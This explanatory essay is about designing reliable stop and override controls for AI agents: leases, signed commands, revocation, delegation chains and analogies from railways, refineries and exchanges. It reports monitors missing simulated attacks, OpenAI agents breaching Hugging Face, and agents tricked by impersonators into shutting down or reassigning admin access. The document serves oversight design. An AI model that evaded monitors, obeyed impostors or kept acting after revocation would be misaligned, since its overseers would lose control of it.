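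Steering depends on software recognising bad actions, which it does unreliably. Axios reports that when Anthropic tested its automated monitoring against 40 simulated attacks in ten trials, the monitoring missed half of them in every trial and caught only 8 every time. The attacks were designed for the test, so the figures are weak evidence about ordinary mistakes, and monitoring isn't the same as steering. But both rely on an automated judgement about what an agent is doing, and somebody has to be able to intervene when that judgement is wrong.

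Check Point wants every agent to have a kill switch as a last resort. If an attacker takes over an agent, it wants the stop to be immediate and automatic, because people can't react at machine speed. Some incidents develop more slowly. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before its agents breached Hugging Face. That is OpenAI's own judgement in hindsight, but a day is long enough for a person to use even a slow stop.

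The complaint about lost work is strongest against an emergency stop, because a broad halt can disrupt a lot of work. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused research workloads in which its most advanced models could run code or use the internet, and TechSpot reports that only some had resumed by the time OpenAI described the measures. Gracefully pausing one agent is far less disruptive. A company can therefore pause an agent automatically when an alarm is doubtful, have a person check the alarm, and reserve the automatic emergency stop for clear signs of an attack. If the alarm was false, the purchasing agent resumes a few minutes later and some invoices go out slightly late.

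## How can an operator be sure that an override arrived?

The operator presses "Emergency stop" and vendor A's console displays "Success". The message could stand for any of four reports.

| Report | What it establishes | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Received | The command reached vendor A's server | Anything, if the server doesn't act on it |
| Accepted | Vendor A checked the sender's authority and undertook to carry out the command | More payments, until an enforcement point applies the command |
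| Agent halted | Every enforcement point refuses the agent's new actions | Payments already with bank D go through; vendor C's agent books more lorries |
| All effects ended | Nothing the agent set in motion can cause a further change | No new effects, though the earlier ones still stand |

Even the weakest report, "received", is useful, because if it doesn't appear within a few seconds, the operator can ring the bank instead of waiting. But an operator who reads "received" as "halted" will stop watching while the payments continue. Vendors have no common way to send any of these reports. One of the gaps Wu lists in current practice is the lack of a standard interface through which an authorised outsider can signal an intervention and receive a guaranteed response.

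The fourth report is the hardest to get because it has to come from companies that never received the stop command. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that revoking the agent's credential doesn't show whether a service completed an earlier request. The operator therefore has to ask bank D.

### A revocation that arrived and changed nothing

Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, measured how far apart these reports can be. They built a system in which an identity server sends a revocation to two receiving servers, each of which passes it to four tool gateways. They then blocked the second server's connection to its gateways and left everything else working.

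Both receiving servers acknowledged the revocation and stored it, so the sender saw a successful delivery. The first server's gateways refused all their calls. The second server's gateways never got the revocation and let through all 112 of their calls, out of 225 across both servers. The result was the same in all 30 rounds, and again when the researchers rebuilt the system on new machines.

The proportion, about half, doesn't measure how often this happens in practice, because the researchers chose which calls would go through the blocked server. The experiment does show that acknowledgements look identical whether or not the gateways enforce a revocation. Liu and colleagues also tested revocation on a live agent doing ten file and database tasks. When the revocation reached the gateways, they refused all 31 of the agent's later calls. When it reached only the receiving servers' storage,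 the agent made 344 more calls, which produced 145 changes.

They propose a monitor that declares a revocation complete only if every gateway on a fixed list has confirmed it and the files and databases show no forbidden change during a set period. A late confirmation can't undo a change that has already happened. The company could do the same by comparing the gateways' confirmations with its bank statement. It would have to choose the period carefully, because five minutes without a payment is good evidence that an agent that pays every 10 seconds has stopped, but almost no evidence for one that pays once a month. The check also misses any gateway that isn't on the list.

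### The two generals problem

More acknowledgements can't remove the doubt completely if the link between the two sides is unreliable. *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) shows this with the classic story of two generals. Two divisions of an army camp on hills on either side of an enemy. They will win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone will lose. The generals can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture.

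General A sends General B the message "attack at dawn" but can't tell whether it arrived, so B sends a reply. B can't tell whether the reply arrived, and B knows that A won't attack without it. A could acknowledge the reply, but then A couldn't tell whether the acknowledgment arrived.

Suppose that a fixed number of messages were enough, and take the smallest such number. Whoever sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. The other general must then attack even if it didn't arrive, or the sender would attack alone. The last message was therefore unnecessary, which contradicts the assumption that the number was the smallest. *A computer scientist looks at game theory* traces the difficulty to common knowledge, which no message over an unreliable link can create: each general must know of the attack, know that the other knows, and so on without end.

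Stopping an agent is easier than coordinating the attack in the two generals problem, because vendor A can halt the agent without waiting to learn whether its reply reached the operator. If the reply arrives, the operator knows the command got through. If it doesn't, the operator can't tell whether the reply or the command was lost, and if the command was lost, the agent is still making payments. Sending the command again does no harm and usually works, unless the link is completely down.

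The generals' problem applies in full when two things must happen together. Suppose the company has a backup agent that should take over payments as soon as the first one halts. If both run, suppliers may be paid twice. If neither runs, invoices are paid late. Over an unreliable link, the company can't guarantee a handover with neither an overlap nor a gap, so it has to risk one of them. A gap does less harm, so the first agent should halt whenever it stops receiving messages from the company, and the backup should wait until the first has had time to halt.

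### Making silence mean stop

A heartbeat is a short message that a program sends at regular intervals to show that it is working. Heartbeats from the purchasing agent would let the company detect a broken link, but its stop command would still have to cross that link. With a lease, the company instead keeps sending permission to act, and an enforcement point near the agent refuses its actions once the permission runs out. The operator can then stop the agent by no longer renewing the permission, which doesn't require any message to arrive.

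*Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) introduced the idea for shared files. A file server lets a workstation use its own copy of a file for, say, 10 seconds and doesn't change the original in that time without the workstation's approval. If a change is waiting and the workstation stops responding, the server makes the change once the 10 seconds are over, without having to determine whether the workstation crashed or the cable broke.

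In a simulation based on recorded file traffic, a lease of only 10 seconds cut the number of checking messages to about a tenth of what the server handled when workstations asked every time. The recording came from a single workstation in the 1980s, so the exact reduction won't carry over to payments. A bank in effect grants a zero-length lease if it checks a token on every call, and an unlimited one if the token never expires.

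For the purchasing agent, suppose that:

- the company's lease service sends a renewal every 10 seconds;
- each renewal reaches the tool gateway within 2 seconds or not at all;
- each one allows the gateway to pass payments for 35 seconds from its arrival.

The service sends its last renewal at 14:00:00. It arrives by 14:00:02, so the lease ends by 14:00:37. The agent makes one payment every 10 seconds, so at most four can pass the gateway in those 37 seconds. The fourth may take a few more seconds to complete. The operator should also send an ordinary stop command, which will normally take effect much sooner. Even if that command is lost and no reply comes, the operator can be sure at 14:00:37 that the gateway is refusing payments. Gray and Cheriton describe this as drawing conclusions from the passage of time, possibly without any communication.

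The price is an occasional false stop. Two lost renewals in a row do no harm, because the next one arrives after 32 seconds at most. Three in a row let the lease run out. If 1% of renewals are lost, each independently of the others, the chance that one arrives and the next three don't is

0.99 × 0.01³ ≈ 1 in a million

The service sends 8,640 renewals a day to each agent, so an agent suffers a false stop about once in 117 days. That sounds rare, but a company with 1,000 agents would have nearly nine a day. A longer lease has fewer false stops and lets more payments through:

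| Lease | Latest end after the last renewal | Payments at most | False stops, one agent | False stops, 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 seconds | 27 seconds | 3 | One every 28 hours | About 855 a day |
| 35 seconds | 37 seconds | 4 | One every 117 days | Nearly 9 a day |
| 45 seconds | 47 seconds | 5 | One every 32 years | One every 12 days |

False stops can also be very short. After three lost renewals, the fourth arrives about five seconds after the lease ends. If the gateway accepts it, the agent resumes and one payment goes out slightly late. A lapsed lease should therefore work like PackML's "suspend", which ends by itself. An operator's stop has to last until a person clears it, so the lease service must record the stop and reject renewals until then.

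### What a lease takes for granted

Real networks tend to lose messages in bursts. A 30-second outage at vendor A would block three renewals in a row for every agent there, so the company might see no false stops for weeks and then 1,000 at once. Sending renewals by several routes helps. *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a design for supercomputers in which the machine running an agent requests its own renewals. When its lease is about to lapse, the machine sends the request to every coordinator it can reach instead of just one, so a single faulty coordinator can't cut it off.

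The 2-second limit on delay is another weak point. A renewal that arrives after a minute in a queue would revive a lease that should be over. The supercomputer design avoids this by counting the lease from when the machine sent its request, less a safety margin. A slow reply then uses up part of the lease and can't extend it.

The gateway also has to measure the time itself, because it may be cut off from everyone else when the lease ends. Its clock must run at roughly the right speed, but it doesn't need to show the right time. Gray and Cheriton point out that each clock's errors are dangerous in only one direction. If the gateway's clock runs 10% slow, the 35-second lease lasts about 39 seconds. If the company's clock runs fast, the company may start the backup agent while the first can still pay. The opposite errors only end a lease early or prolong the wait.

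A gateway outside the agent has to check the lease at the moment a payment passes through. If the harness did the checking, it could find a valid lease at second 34, freeze for a minute because its server is overloaded, and send the payment when it resumes. The gateway would refuse that payment because the lease would no longer be valid.

Finally, the renewals must depend on the operator. If the company runs a spare lease service in another building and the operator's stop doesn't reach it, the spare will keep renewing the lease and the agent will keep making payments. With three services, two of which must agree to each renewal, one that has lost contact with the others can't keep the agent running.

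In *AI Agent Kill Switches*, an article for a company that sells agent controls, Kelly argues that regular signals, or heartbeats, are also easier to trust than a stop button. Operators use the button only in emergencies, so its faults can build up unnoticed. For example, a change to the login procedure might make the revocation command return an error that nobody reads. Heartbeats run all the time, and a fault in them stops the agent by mistake, which people notice.

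Kelly is right about the renewals, but the argument doesn't cover the expiry. A gateway that ignores the end of a lease works perfectly as long as renewals keep arriving. A company that expects nine false stops a day and sees none for a month should check that its leases expire at all, for example by withholding renewals from one agent for a minute.

### How a stop misses a new agent

The purchasing agent has handed deliveries to vendor C's agent, which asks carriers' agents for lorries. The simplest way to stop them all is for each agent's harness to pass the command to every agent it has given work. If each of three links loses 1% of commands, about 3% of stops won't reach the last agent at the first attempt.

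*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that revoking a credential should also invalidate every credential derived from it, so that agents further down the chain lose their authority without a separate command to each. This works for credentials that the purchasing agent passed on, but not for a credential that vendor C issued to its own agent, which may also be working for other customers.

Timing causes a subtler failure:

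1. At 14:00:00 the console asks vendor A for a list of the purchasing agent's sub-agents and receives two names.
2. At 14:00:01 the purchasing agent starts a third sub-agent to chase a late delivery.
3. At 14:00:02 the console stops the purchasing agent and the two sub-agents on the list.

The console can show that everything has halted while a third sub-agent is still working. Checking the list of sub-agents again would reveal it, unless it has started a fourth by then.

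The remedy is to ban new delegation before making the list. In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) begin a shutdown with an indivisible step that retires the agent's authority and prevents anyone from issuing more under it. The third sub-agent then either already exists, and so appears on the list, or can't start. Next, each service the agent could still affect, such as bank D, blocks the retired authority and reports what it accepted before the block.

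Both steps are necessary. In Zhu and Wang's tests, an action the agent had scheduled earlier still went through after a cancellation, and also after the authority was retired without barriers. With the barriers, the late action failed, even after a restart. The test suite was small and involved no real outside providers, so it confirms the logic of the design but doesn't show that banks or carriers would adopt it.

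Kelly cites advice from Arize, a company that monitors AI systems, that the software running the agents must record which agent started which, because a model can't do this reliably. Arize also recommends suppressing the "task complete" notice that a stopped run might otherwise send. Vendor C's agent might dispatch a lorry if it received such a notice for a half-finished order.

Leases also stop agents that a list misses, provided that no sub-agent's lease outlasts its parent's. If every agent could give the next one a fresh 35 seconds whenever its own lease was valid, the purchasing agent could renew vendor C's agent just before its own lease ended at second 37. Vendor C's agent could then renew a carrier's agent just before its own lease ended at second 74, and the carrier's agent would run until second 111. If each agent may pass on only the time it has left, the last lease ends by second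 41, because each further link adds only its 2-second delay.

### Is anything still working?

After the stop has gone down the chain, the operator still needs to know when the last agent has finished. Dijkstra and Scholten (1979) solved this problem for any network of machines that hand work to one another. In their scheme, each machine must eventually answer every message that brings it work. It keeps two counts:

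- *C*, the messages it has received and not yet answered;
- *D*, the messages it has sent that await an answer.

A machine may send an answer if *C* > 1, or if *C* = 1 and *D* = 0. In other words, it must hold back its last answer until everyone it gave work to has answered, and also until it has no more work to send. The last answer goes to whoever first gave it work. With the purchasing agent, this happens:

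1. The console gives the purchasing agent its task, so the console awaits one answer.
2. The purchasing agent hands a delivery to vendor C's agent and awaits one answer.
3. Vendor C's agent asks two carriers' agents for a lorry and awaits two.
4. The operator's stop travels down the chain. The first carrier's agent has nothing left to do and answers immediately.
5. The second completes a booking in progress and answers 30 seconds later. Vendor C's agent now awaits nothing, so it answers the purchasing agent.
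6. The purchasing agent answers the console, whose count falls to zero.

Dijkstra and Scholten proved that the console's count is zero only if all the work has ended, and that it reaches zero within a limited number of steps after the work ends. The proof holds even if the agents pass work round in a circle, for example when a carrier's agent asks the purchasing agent for the number of a loading bay. Nobody needs a complete list of agents if starting a sub-agent counts as sending it a message, because the agent that started it then can't give its last answer until the sub-agent has answered.

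The scheme detects that work has ended but does not end it. It also assumes that answers arrive. If the second carrier's server breaks down for good, vendor C's agent waits forever and the operator never gets the all-clear, which is the safer way to fail.

Zhu and Wang point out that actions can still occur after every agent is idle. For example, a payment dated next Tuesday may still be in a queue. Their method also checks queues, timers and reservations, and gives one of three verdicts. The shutdown is complete if every company has put up its barrier and accounted for its part. It is incomplete if, say, bank D reports a scheduled payment that can still go out. If vendor C doesn't answer and nothing else is known to be open, the verdict is "indeterminate", and waiting longer never changes that to a success. An operator's console needs this third verdict too, because many consoles would show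 a timeout as a failure or, worse, as a completed stop.

### Stock exchanges and web browsers

Two industries have faced the question of what silence should mean, and they gave opposite answers.

On an electronic exchange, a firm's software sends in orders, many of which wait until somebody takes the other side. A kill function cancels all of a firm's waiting orders and blocks new ones. Many exchanges also offer cancel-on-disconnect, for when the firm can't send a command. The firm's software and the exchange send each other heartbeats, and if these stop or the connection closes, the exchange automatically cancels the waiting orders.

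The exchange can do this because it has a complete list of the firm's orders there, can cancel them without anyone's consent, and can report what happened to each. This is close to the fourth report in the table at the start of this section, but covers only one exchange. Completed trades still stand, and orders at other exchanges need separate arrangements.

An automatic cancellation can also do damage. A firm may buy shares and then place an order to sell a related contract that offsets the risk. If the connection drops before the second order is filled, the exchange cancels that order and the firm is left with the risk. For this reason, exchanges often let firms choose whether to use automatic cancellation.

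Bank D could offer something similar for payments in the 30-minute hold described earlier. If the company's control connection dropped and stayed down, the bank would cancel the waiting payments or extend the hold. Extending the hold is gentler, because a brief fault would only delay the invoices and nobody would have to resubmit them.

Web browsers took the other approach. A website proves its identity with a certificate from a certificate authority. If a thief steals the site's secret key, the authority revokes the certificate, and a browser can check with the authority whether a certificate has been revoked. For years, browsers that got no answer generally accepted the certificate anyway. A thief who impersonates a website often controls the victim's connection, for instance in a café, and can block the check, so it tended to fail in the situation it was designed for.

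Browser makers had good reasons to accept a certificate when the revocation check got no answer. If they had rejected it, one broken server at a certificate authority could have made every website that authority had certified unreachable. Hotel networks that block all traffic until the guest logs in would also have blocked the check, and perhaps the login page with it. Browsers now rely more on lists of revoked certificates that they download in advance, and certificate lifetimes have become shorter, so a certificate lapses sooner unless it is renewed.

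The two industries differ in who is harmed by a false stop. A trading firm that chooses cancel-on-disconnect bears the cost of a cancelled order but also avoids the loss from a runaway program. A browser that refused certificates would have harmed users and websites because of a fault at a third company. The purchasing company resembles the trading firm, since it suffers from both late invoices and stolen money. But a supplier that runs a gateway for thousands of companies is closer to the browser maker. It will get complaints about every false stop and few about a missed one, so it may well prefer to let payments through. Customers should find out whether their gateway blocks payments or lets them through when it fails, before they need to rely on it.

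### When the network splits

Suppose a fault cuts the company off from vendor A while vendor A can still reach bank D. The operator can't reach the gateway, which runs beside the harness. The gateway can fail open, so that payments continue, or fail closed, so that they halt. No design can keep the agent working throughout the split and also guarantee that the operator can stop it during that time. A lease is a compromise that lets the agent work for up to 37 more seconds and then halts it.

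The later Andrew file system took the opposite approach, according to Gray and Cheriton. When its server couldn't reach a workstation, it went ahead with changes anyway, and the workstation might continue using an outdated copy. The workstation checked with the server every ten minutes, which limited the damage. That delay may be acceptable for a document, but the purchasing agent could make 60 payments in ten minutes.

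ZeroCopy sells a signing service for trading agents. Every trade needs a signature, and the signing key is kept in an isolated part of the machine that the agent can't access. If the service is unreachable, trading halts. ZeroCopy's advertisement claims that traditional software switches fail open, meaning that the agent keeps trading if the program that checks for a stop crashes. This isn't true of a switch that requires explicit permission before each trade. ZeroCopy's design also prevents an agent from selling a holding that is losing value while the signing service is down, a drawback the advertisement doesn't emphasise.

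A company doesn't have to make the same choice for everything its agent does.

| Activity | When the lease ends | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Payments to new suppliers | Halt | The company may never recover a wrong payment, and a late one costs little |
| Rent and electricity | Continue up to a fixed total | The company knows the recipients and the most it can lose |
| Messages to the driver of a lorry with frozen food | Continue until delivery | The food may spoil if nobody answers |
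| Logs and fraud alerts | Continue, with a local copy | Staff will need them once the link is back |

The second row matters in a long outage. If the link fails at six on Friday evening and nobody repairs it until eight on Monday morning, a strict rule blocks every payment for 62 hours. Staff who have been through such a weekend may ask for much longer leases. A small allowance for known bills removes most of the reason to ask. Bank D should enforce the total, because the operator can still reach the bank when the link to vendor A is down.

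The company could also move the gateway to its own premises. A network split between the company and vendor A would then cut the agent off from the gateway, halting payments without needing a lease. But every fault in the company's internet connection would also halt payments.

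## Who may send an override, and how are false ones prevented?

Anyone who can send commands to the gateway can control the agent, so attackers will target the override channel. A competitor who can forge a stop command can shut down the company's purchasing on its busiest day. A fraudster who can forge a resume command, or replay an old one, can restart an agent that the operator stopped because it was paying the fraudster. A false resume is usually worse than a false stop, because the operator believes the agent has halted and may no longer be watching it.

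Attackers have already targeted this kind of industrial equipment. Perez describes Triton, malware that investigators found in 2017 at a petrochemical plant (in Saudi Arabia, according to press reports). The attackers built it to reprogram the controllers that bring the plant to a safe state, and it was discovered only because it accidentally shut the plant down.

### An agent that obeyed a stranger

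*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira and colleagues, 2026), which reports tests on agents that people could contact through the chat service Discord, shows that an agent can obey an impostor when the model itself judges who is giving it orders. A researcher who didn't own the agent took the owner's display name, "Chris". In the channel where the two had already talked, the agent detected that the account's permanent user ID hadn't changed and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where the agent couldn't see the earlier conversation. There it accepted the name and complied with requests to shut down, delete its files and reassign administrator access.

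Several researchers failed to pass as the owner before one succeeded, and in another test an agent rejected more than 14 variations of fake authority tags. Shapira and colleagues describe their experiments as simple case studies, so the results don't establish a failure rate. But an override needs a check that works every time, so a model that usually spots impostors isn't enough.

Putting the owner's user ID in the agent's standing instructions would have helped on Discord, but it would help less with an agent that works across several services, because those services may not share a user ID. The broader lesson in *Agents of Chaos* is that a displayed name can't replace cryptographic proof or several independent checks of identity. Ordinary software at an enforcement point can run such checks before the model sees the command.

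### What a signed command contains

A digital signature can supply the proof. The operator's device uses a secret key it holds to compute a signature from the command's text. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the secret key produced the signature and that nobody has changed the text since. The text needs at least six fields.

| Field | Example | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
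| Issuer | Operator 3 at the purchasing company | The gateway can't tell whose rights to check |
| Target | The purchasing agent, at vendor A's gateway | An attacker could use the command on another of the company's agents |
| Scope | All payments | A stop meant for payments might also cut off messages to a lorry driver |
| Command | Emergency stop | The gateway wouldn't know whether to stop, pause or resume |
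| Sequence number | 42 | An attacker could send an old command again |
| Expiry | 18:00 | A command that somebody held back for a week could still take effect |

The gateway first checks the signature, then checks whether the issuer may send this command for this target and scope. If a warehouse manager may only pause the agent, the gateway should reject a resume command from that manager even if the signature is genuine. The gateway accepts a command only until its expiry time, but a stop it has accepted remains in force after that time until a person clears it.

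Sequence numbers and expiry times protect against replay, in which an attacker copies a genuine command and sends it again later. Suppose a fraudster can copy and delay the traffic between the company and the gateway:

1. At 13:50 the operator resumes the agent after a short pause for maintenance. This is command 41, and it expires at 14:05. The fraudster keeps a copy.
2. At 14:00 the operator notices the unknown supplier and sends an emergency stop, command 42. The gateway accepts it and records 42 as the highest number so far.
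3. At 14:03 the fraudster sends the copy of command 41. The signature is genuine and the command hasn't expired.
4. The gateway refuses it, because 41 is lower than 42.

Without the sequence number, the agent would start paying again at 14:03, and 162 more payments would go out by half past two.

The number alone doesn't protect against a command that is intercepted and delivered later. At 16:00 the operator decides to restart the agent and sends command 43, but the fraudster intercepts it, so the agent stays halted. The operator then finds another doubtful invoice and decides to leave the agent halted over the weekend. Because it has already stopped, the operator sends no new stop command. At midnight the fraudster delivers command 43. Its number is higher than 42, so only the expiry time prevents a restart.

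A resume should expire within minutes. A stop can stay valid longer, because a gateway that rejects a genuine stop for being late leaves the agent running. A replayed stop does little harm, since any later resume will have a higher number.

The gateway has to store the highest command number where a crash or a restored backup can't reset it. Otherwise, it could accept command 41 again. If several people can send commands, all commands to a given agent must share one series of numbers. With separate counts, one manager's old resume command might be numbered 90 and take precedence over the operator's stop command.

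### Must vendor C obey vendor A's customer?

A valid signature identifies who sent a stop but doesn't oblige vendor C to obey it. Vendor C may be reluctant because its agent works for many customers and carriers may charge for cancelled lorries. In *AI Kill Switches*, an analysis for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues (2026) call whoever has technical control of a switch the "intervention owner". This may be neither the developer nor the owner of the technology. Perez points to a worse case, in which different parties hold the permissions needed for a lasting halt and none of them can impose one alone.

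Before the purchasing company can stop its deliveries at vendor C, it needs:

- a contract in which vendor C agrees to accept certain commands within a certain time, and which settles who pays for cancelled lorries;
- a certificate, meaning a statement by an organisation both sides trust that a particular public key belongs to the purchasing company;
- a delegated right attached to each task, such as "the purchasing company may pause or cancel work on order 57 until Friday".

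The company may have a contract only with vendor A, which has its own contract with vendor C. Vendor C has then promised the company nothing and can ignore the company's stop command unless the law requires it to comply. Vendor A could forward the command, but that doesn't help if the operator can't reach vendor A. It is better for vendor A to attach the delegated right when it hands over the task, so that vendor C knows from the start whose commands to accept. Vendor C can then pass a narrower version to each carrier, covering only that carrier's lorries. No company in the chain should be able to widen the right.

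Vendor C should obey the purchasing company's override only for that company's own work, because a customer who could stop the whole agent could also stop a competitor's deliveries. The contract should also treat new and existing bookings differently, because Vendor C can stop making new bookings for order 57 immediately and at almost no cost, but whether it can call back a lorry depends on the carrier.

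Agents shouldn't have the authority to stop other agents. In another *Agents of Chaos* test, an outsider manipulated one agent into emailing another to try to shut it down. A harness that passes a stop down the delegation chain should therefore forward the operator's signed command unchanged, and the recipient should reject any stop that an agent wrote.

### When commands conflict

At 14:20 the operator concludes that the alarm was false and sends a resume, but bank D's fraud team wants to keep the payments blocked. Under the precedence rule, the agent may take an action only if no stop or pause applies to that action. An emergency stop outranks a pause, and each resume must name the stop or pause that it clears. The operator's resume clears only the operator's own stop, so the agent can place orders and write emails again but can't make payments while the bank's stop remains in force.

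This rule gives every company with a stop button a veto. Vendor A could keep the agent halted during a dispute over its fees, so the contracts should limit the grounds for a stop and name someone who can lift it if the sender is away. A broad stop also overrides a narrow permission. If a colleague allows messages to the driver of the frozen food lorry and the operator then stops everything, the messages stop too, unless the designers have exempted them in advance.

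Two stops can also be more dangerous than one. In July 2013, as Perez recounts, an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic. The engineer set too few hand brakes to hold the train on their own, so it also relied on air brakes supplied by a running locomotive. When that locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, following the railway's instructions. No other locomotive was running, so the air brakes slowly lost pressure. The train rolled into the town, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

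The purchasing agent could fail in the same way. Suppose the operator blocks payments by having a program at vendor A keep extending the 30-minute hold. If vendor A then shuts down all its servers to help, the hold expires and up to 180 waiting payments go out. The 1898 rule book of London's Metropolitan Railway set a better default. Staff warned drivers of an obstruction with small explosive charges on the rail, and a driver who heard one but saw no further signal had to respond as if to a danger signal. Similarly, once an operator has blocked payments, the bank should release them only when it receives a new approval.

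### One person to stop, two to restart

One proposal is that a single authorised person may stop an agent but two must approve its restart. This makes sense because, for an agent that pays invoices, a mistaken stop delays some payments, while a mistaken restart can send money to a fraudster. Requiring two approvals also protects restarts against a stolen key, which signatures alone can't do. If two managers each have a 1% chance of having their key stolen in a given year, and the thefts are independent, the chance that both keys are stolen that year is 1 in 10,000. But the thefts may not be independent, since one fraudulent email can fool both managers.

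After a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown, but only the qualified operator in charge of the unit can order one. That decision needs an expert because stopping a refinery in the wrong way can release toxic gas. A short graceful pause of the purchasing agent carries no comparable danger, since a mistaken 15-minute pause would make 90 payments slightly late. The company could therefore let any warehouse worker pause the agent's payments for 15 minutes while the operator decides whether to extend the pause.

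Requiring two people to approve a restart makes it harder to restart an agent at weekends. If five managers have the authority and each is reachable 90% of the time during office hours, at least two are reachable more than 99.9% of the time. If each is reachable only 30% of the time on a Sunday, that figure falls to 47%. Managers would be tempted to lend each other their keys, which would let one person approve a restart alone. They might also hesitate to stop the agent, knowing how hard it would be to restart.

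The company should require a second person only for clearing an emergency stop that covers payments. One person can end a graceful pause, and a lapsed lease can end by itself.

The second manager also needs a list of steps to check. When the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, it set no date for the aircraft's return. Perez explains that the regulator lifted the ban only after specifying the corrective actions that airlines had to complete on each aircraft before flying it again. For the purchasing agent, the steps might be to find out how the unknown supplier got into the system, replace the bank credential, and compare the gateway's log with the bank statement. The second manager would confirm that somebody had completed every step, which is more useful than agreeing that the agent seems fine.

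### Perez's four questions

Lawmakers want kill switches for AI, but Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it is still unclear who would trigger one, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. Perez builds a framework from similar questions and also asks whose knowledge counts. The escalator and refinery columns below follow his analysis, and the last column applies it to the example.

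| Question | Escalator | Refinery | Purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can people stop? | The whole machine, immediately and usually safely | The process, in a planned sequence | Separate parts at four companies |
| Who may stop it? | Anyone present | Qualified operators, regulators and courts | The operator and bank D for payments; unclear for vendor C's bookings |
| On what evidence? | A hazard that people can see | Thresholds that standards and licences set in advance | The operator's own suspicion |
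| Whose knowledge counts? | Everyone's | That of certified experts and officials | Only the operator's, unless the company arranges otherwise |

The bigger gaps in the example concern the last two questions, though engineers tend to concentrate on the first. Warehouse staff can see the packaging piling up, and an analyst at bank D may notice that the unknown supplier opened its account last week. Neither can stop the agent, and the operator can't see the warehouse or the supplier's account. Perez finds the same pattern in AI agents generally. Developers, deployers and users each know part of what is going wrong, and the law provides no way to combine what they know.

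More information doesn't help if people misread it. Perez cites a 2014 toxic gas leak at a DuPont plant in Texas that killed four workers. Alarms had sounded in the control room, but the staff blamed a familiar problem with the pipes. A company running AI agents can reduce this risk by agreeing on triggers beforehand, so that nobody has to interpret an alarm under pressure. For example, payments to an account less than 30 days old could pause automatically after three payments within an hour.

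The framework also shows where a system gives no power to the person best placed to act. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent lets a connected oven overheat while the only person at home is a child without an account. Unlike an escalator, the oven has no emergency stop button that anyone nearby can press.

### When an outsider asks for a stop

Suppose vendor C's agent has the wrong address for the purchasing company's warehouse and sends a lorry full of packaging to a farmer's yard every half hour. The farmer can read the carrier's name on the lorry but has never heard of the purchasing company or vendor C. Outsiders can sometimes block an unknown agent from their own systems, as Hugging Face did with OpenAI's agents, but the farmer can't stop the lorries that way.

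Feldgoise and colleagues list what anyone ordering a stop may need to know: where the incident comes from, what would halt it with the least disruption, who controls that mechanism and how to contact them, and how to verify the result. The farmer doesn't know any of this. A workable request would need:

- a reference number on the delivery note that leads to somebody responsible for the agent;
- a contact with the authority to act;
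- evidence, such as a photograph of the lorry and the time it arrived;
- a narrow scope, in this case no more deliveries to this address;
- a quick reply that tells the farmer what will happen next.

The farmer has no key to sign a command with, so the farmer can only send a request for the operator to assess. Railways treat passenger alarms similarly. According to Perez, an alarm on a modern British train applies the brakes if the train is at a platform. Between stations it alerts the driver, who can continue to the next platform, where passengers can get out safely.

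The reply matters because people who hear nothing may act on their own. In 2013, passengers pulled the alarm when smoke filled a London Underground carriage near Holland Park station. The alarm worked as designed, but the passengers saw little or no response, and about thirteen of them climbed out onto the track.

Outsiders will also send false requests. One English train company recorded 219 malicious uses of its alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each. British railway rules impose fines for using an alarm without reasonable cause. The threat of a fine is weaker online, where a competitor could send thousands of requests under invented names. Each false request can affect only one address, which limits the damage. Vendor C could also have its drivers hand over a code on arrival and require that code with each request. If a request included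 a valid code and the operator didn't answer within 15 minutes, vendor C could automatically pause deliveries to that address.

### What a mistaken stop costs

Feldgoise and colleagues point out that a broader stop may cause more disruption. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns of economic harm if people trigger a switch too aggressively or without clear standards. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security adds that smaller companies are likely to depend on the same few models, so withdrawing one would hit them harder.

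The harm from a stop can also continue after the stop ends. After the 2010 blowout on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, the US government ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. A court blocked the order because it treated every rig as being as dangerous as the one that failed, and the government issued another with the same effect. Perez reports that rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, deepwater permits fell by about 71%, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. Some of this might have happened anyway, since the disaster itself gave companies and regulators reasons for caution.

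The usual response is to limit how much each stop affects. In TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot argues that companies should be able to revoke an agent's access to one system without affecting anything else. Help Net Security's *JetStream Security enables on-demand shutdown of compromised AI agents* (2026) describes a similar product that stops a single agent. JetStream Security says the product revokes that agent's own permissions, leaves other agents running and records who stopped it and why, but these are the vendor's claims rather than test results.

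Narrow stops have a further advantage, which is that an operator can justify them on weaker evidence. Let *p* be the chance that the trouble is real, *L* the loss that a correct stop prevents, and *C* the cost of a mistaken one. On average, stopping is worthwhile if

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

Suppose a correct stop would save £18,000 and a mistaken halt of all the company's agents would cost £6,000. The operator should then be more than 25% sure that a stop is needed before halting them. If a mistaken pause of payments to new suppliers costs only £180 and a correct one saves the same £18,000, a 1% chance that it is needed is enough. If the pause prevents only half the loss, the threshold is still only 2%. The operator can therefore pause those payments at the first suspicion and widen the stop if the trouble turns out to be real.

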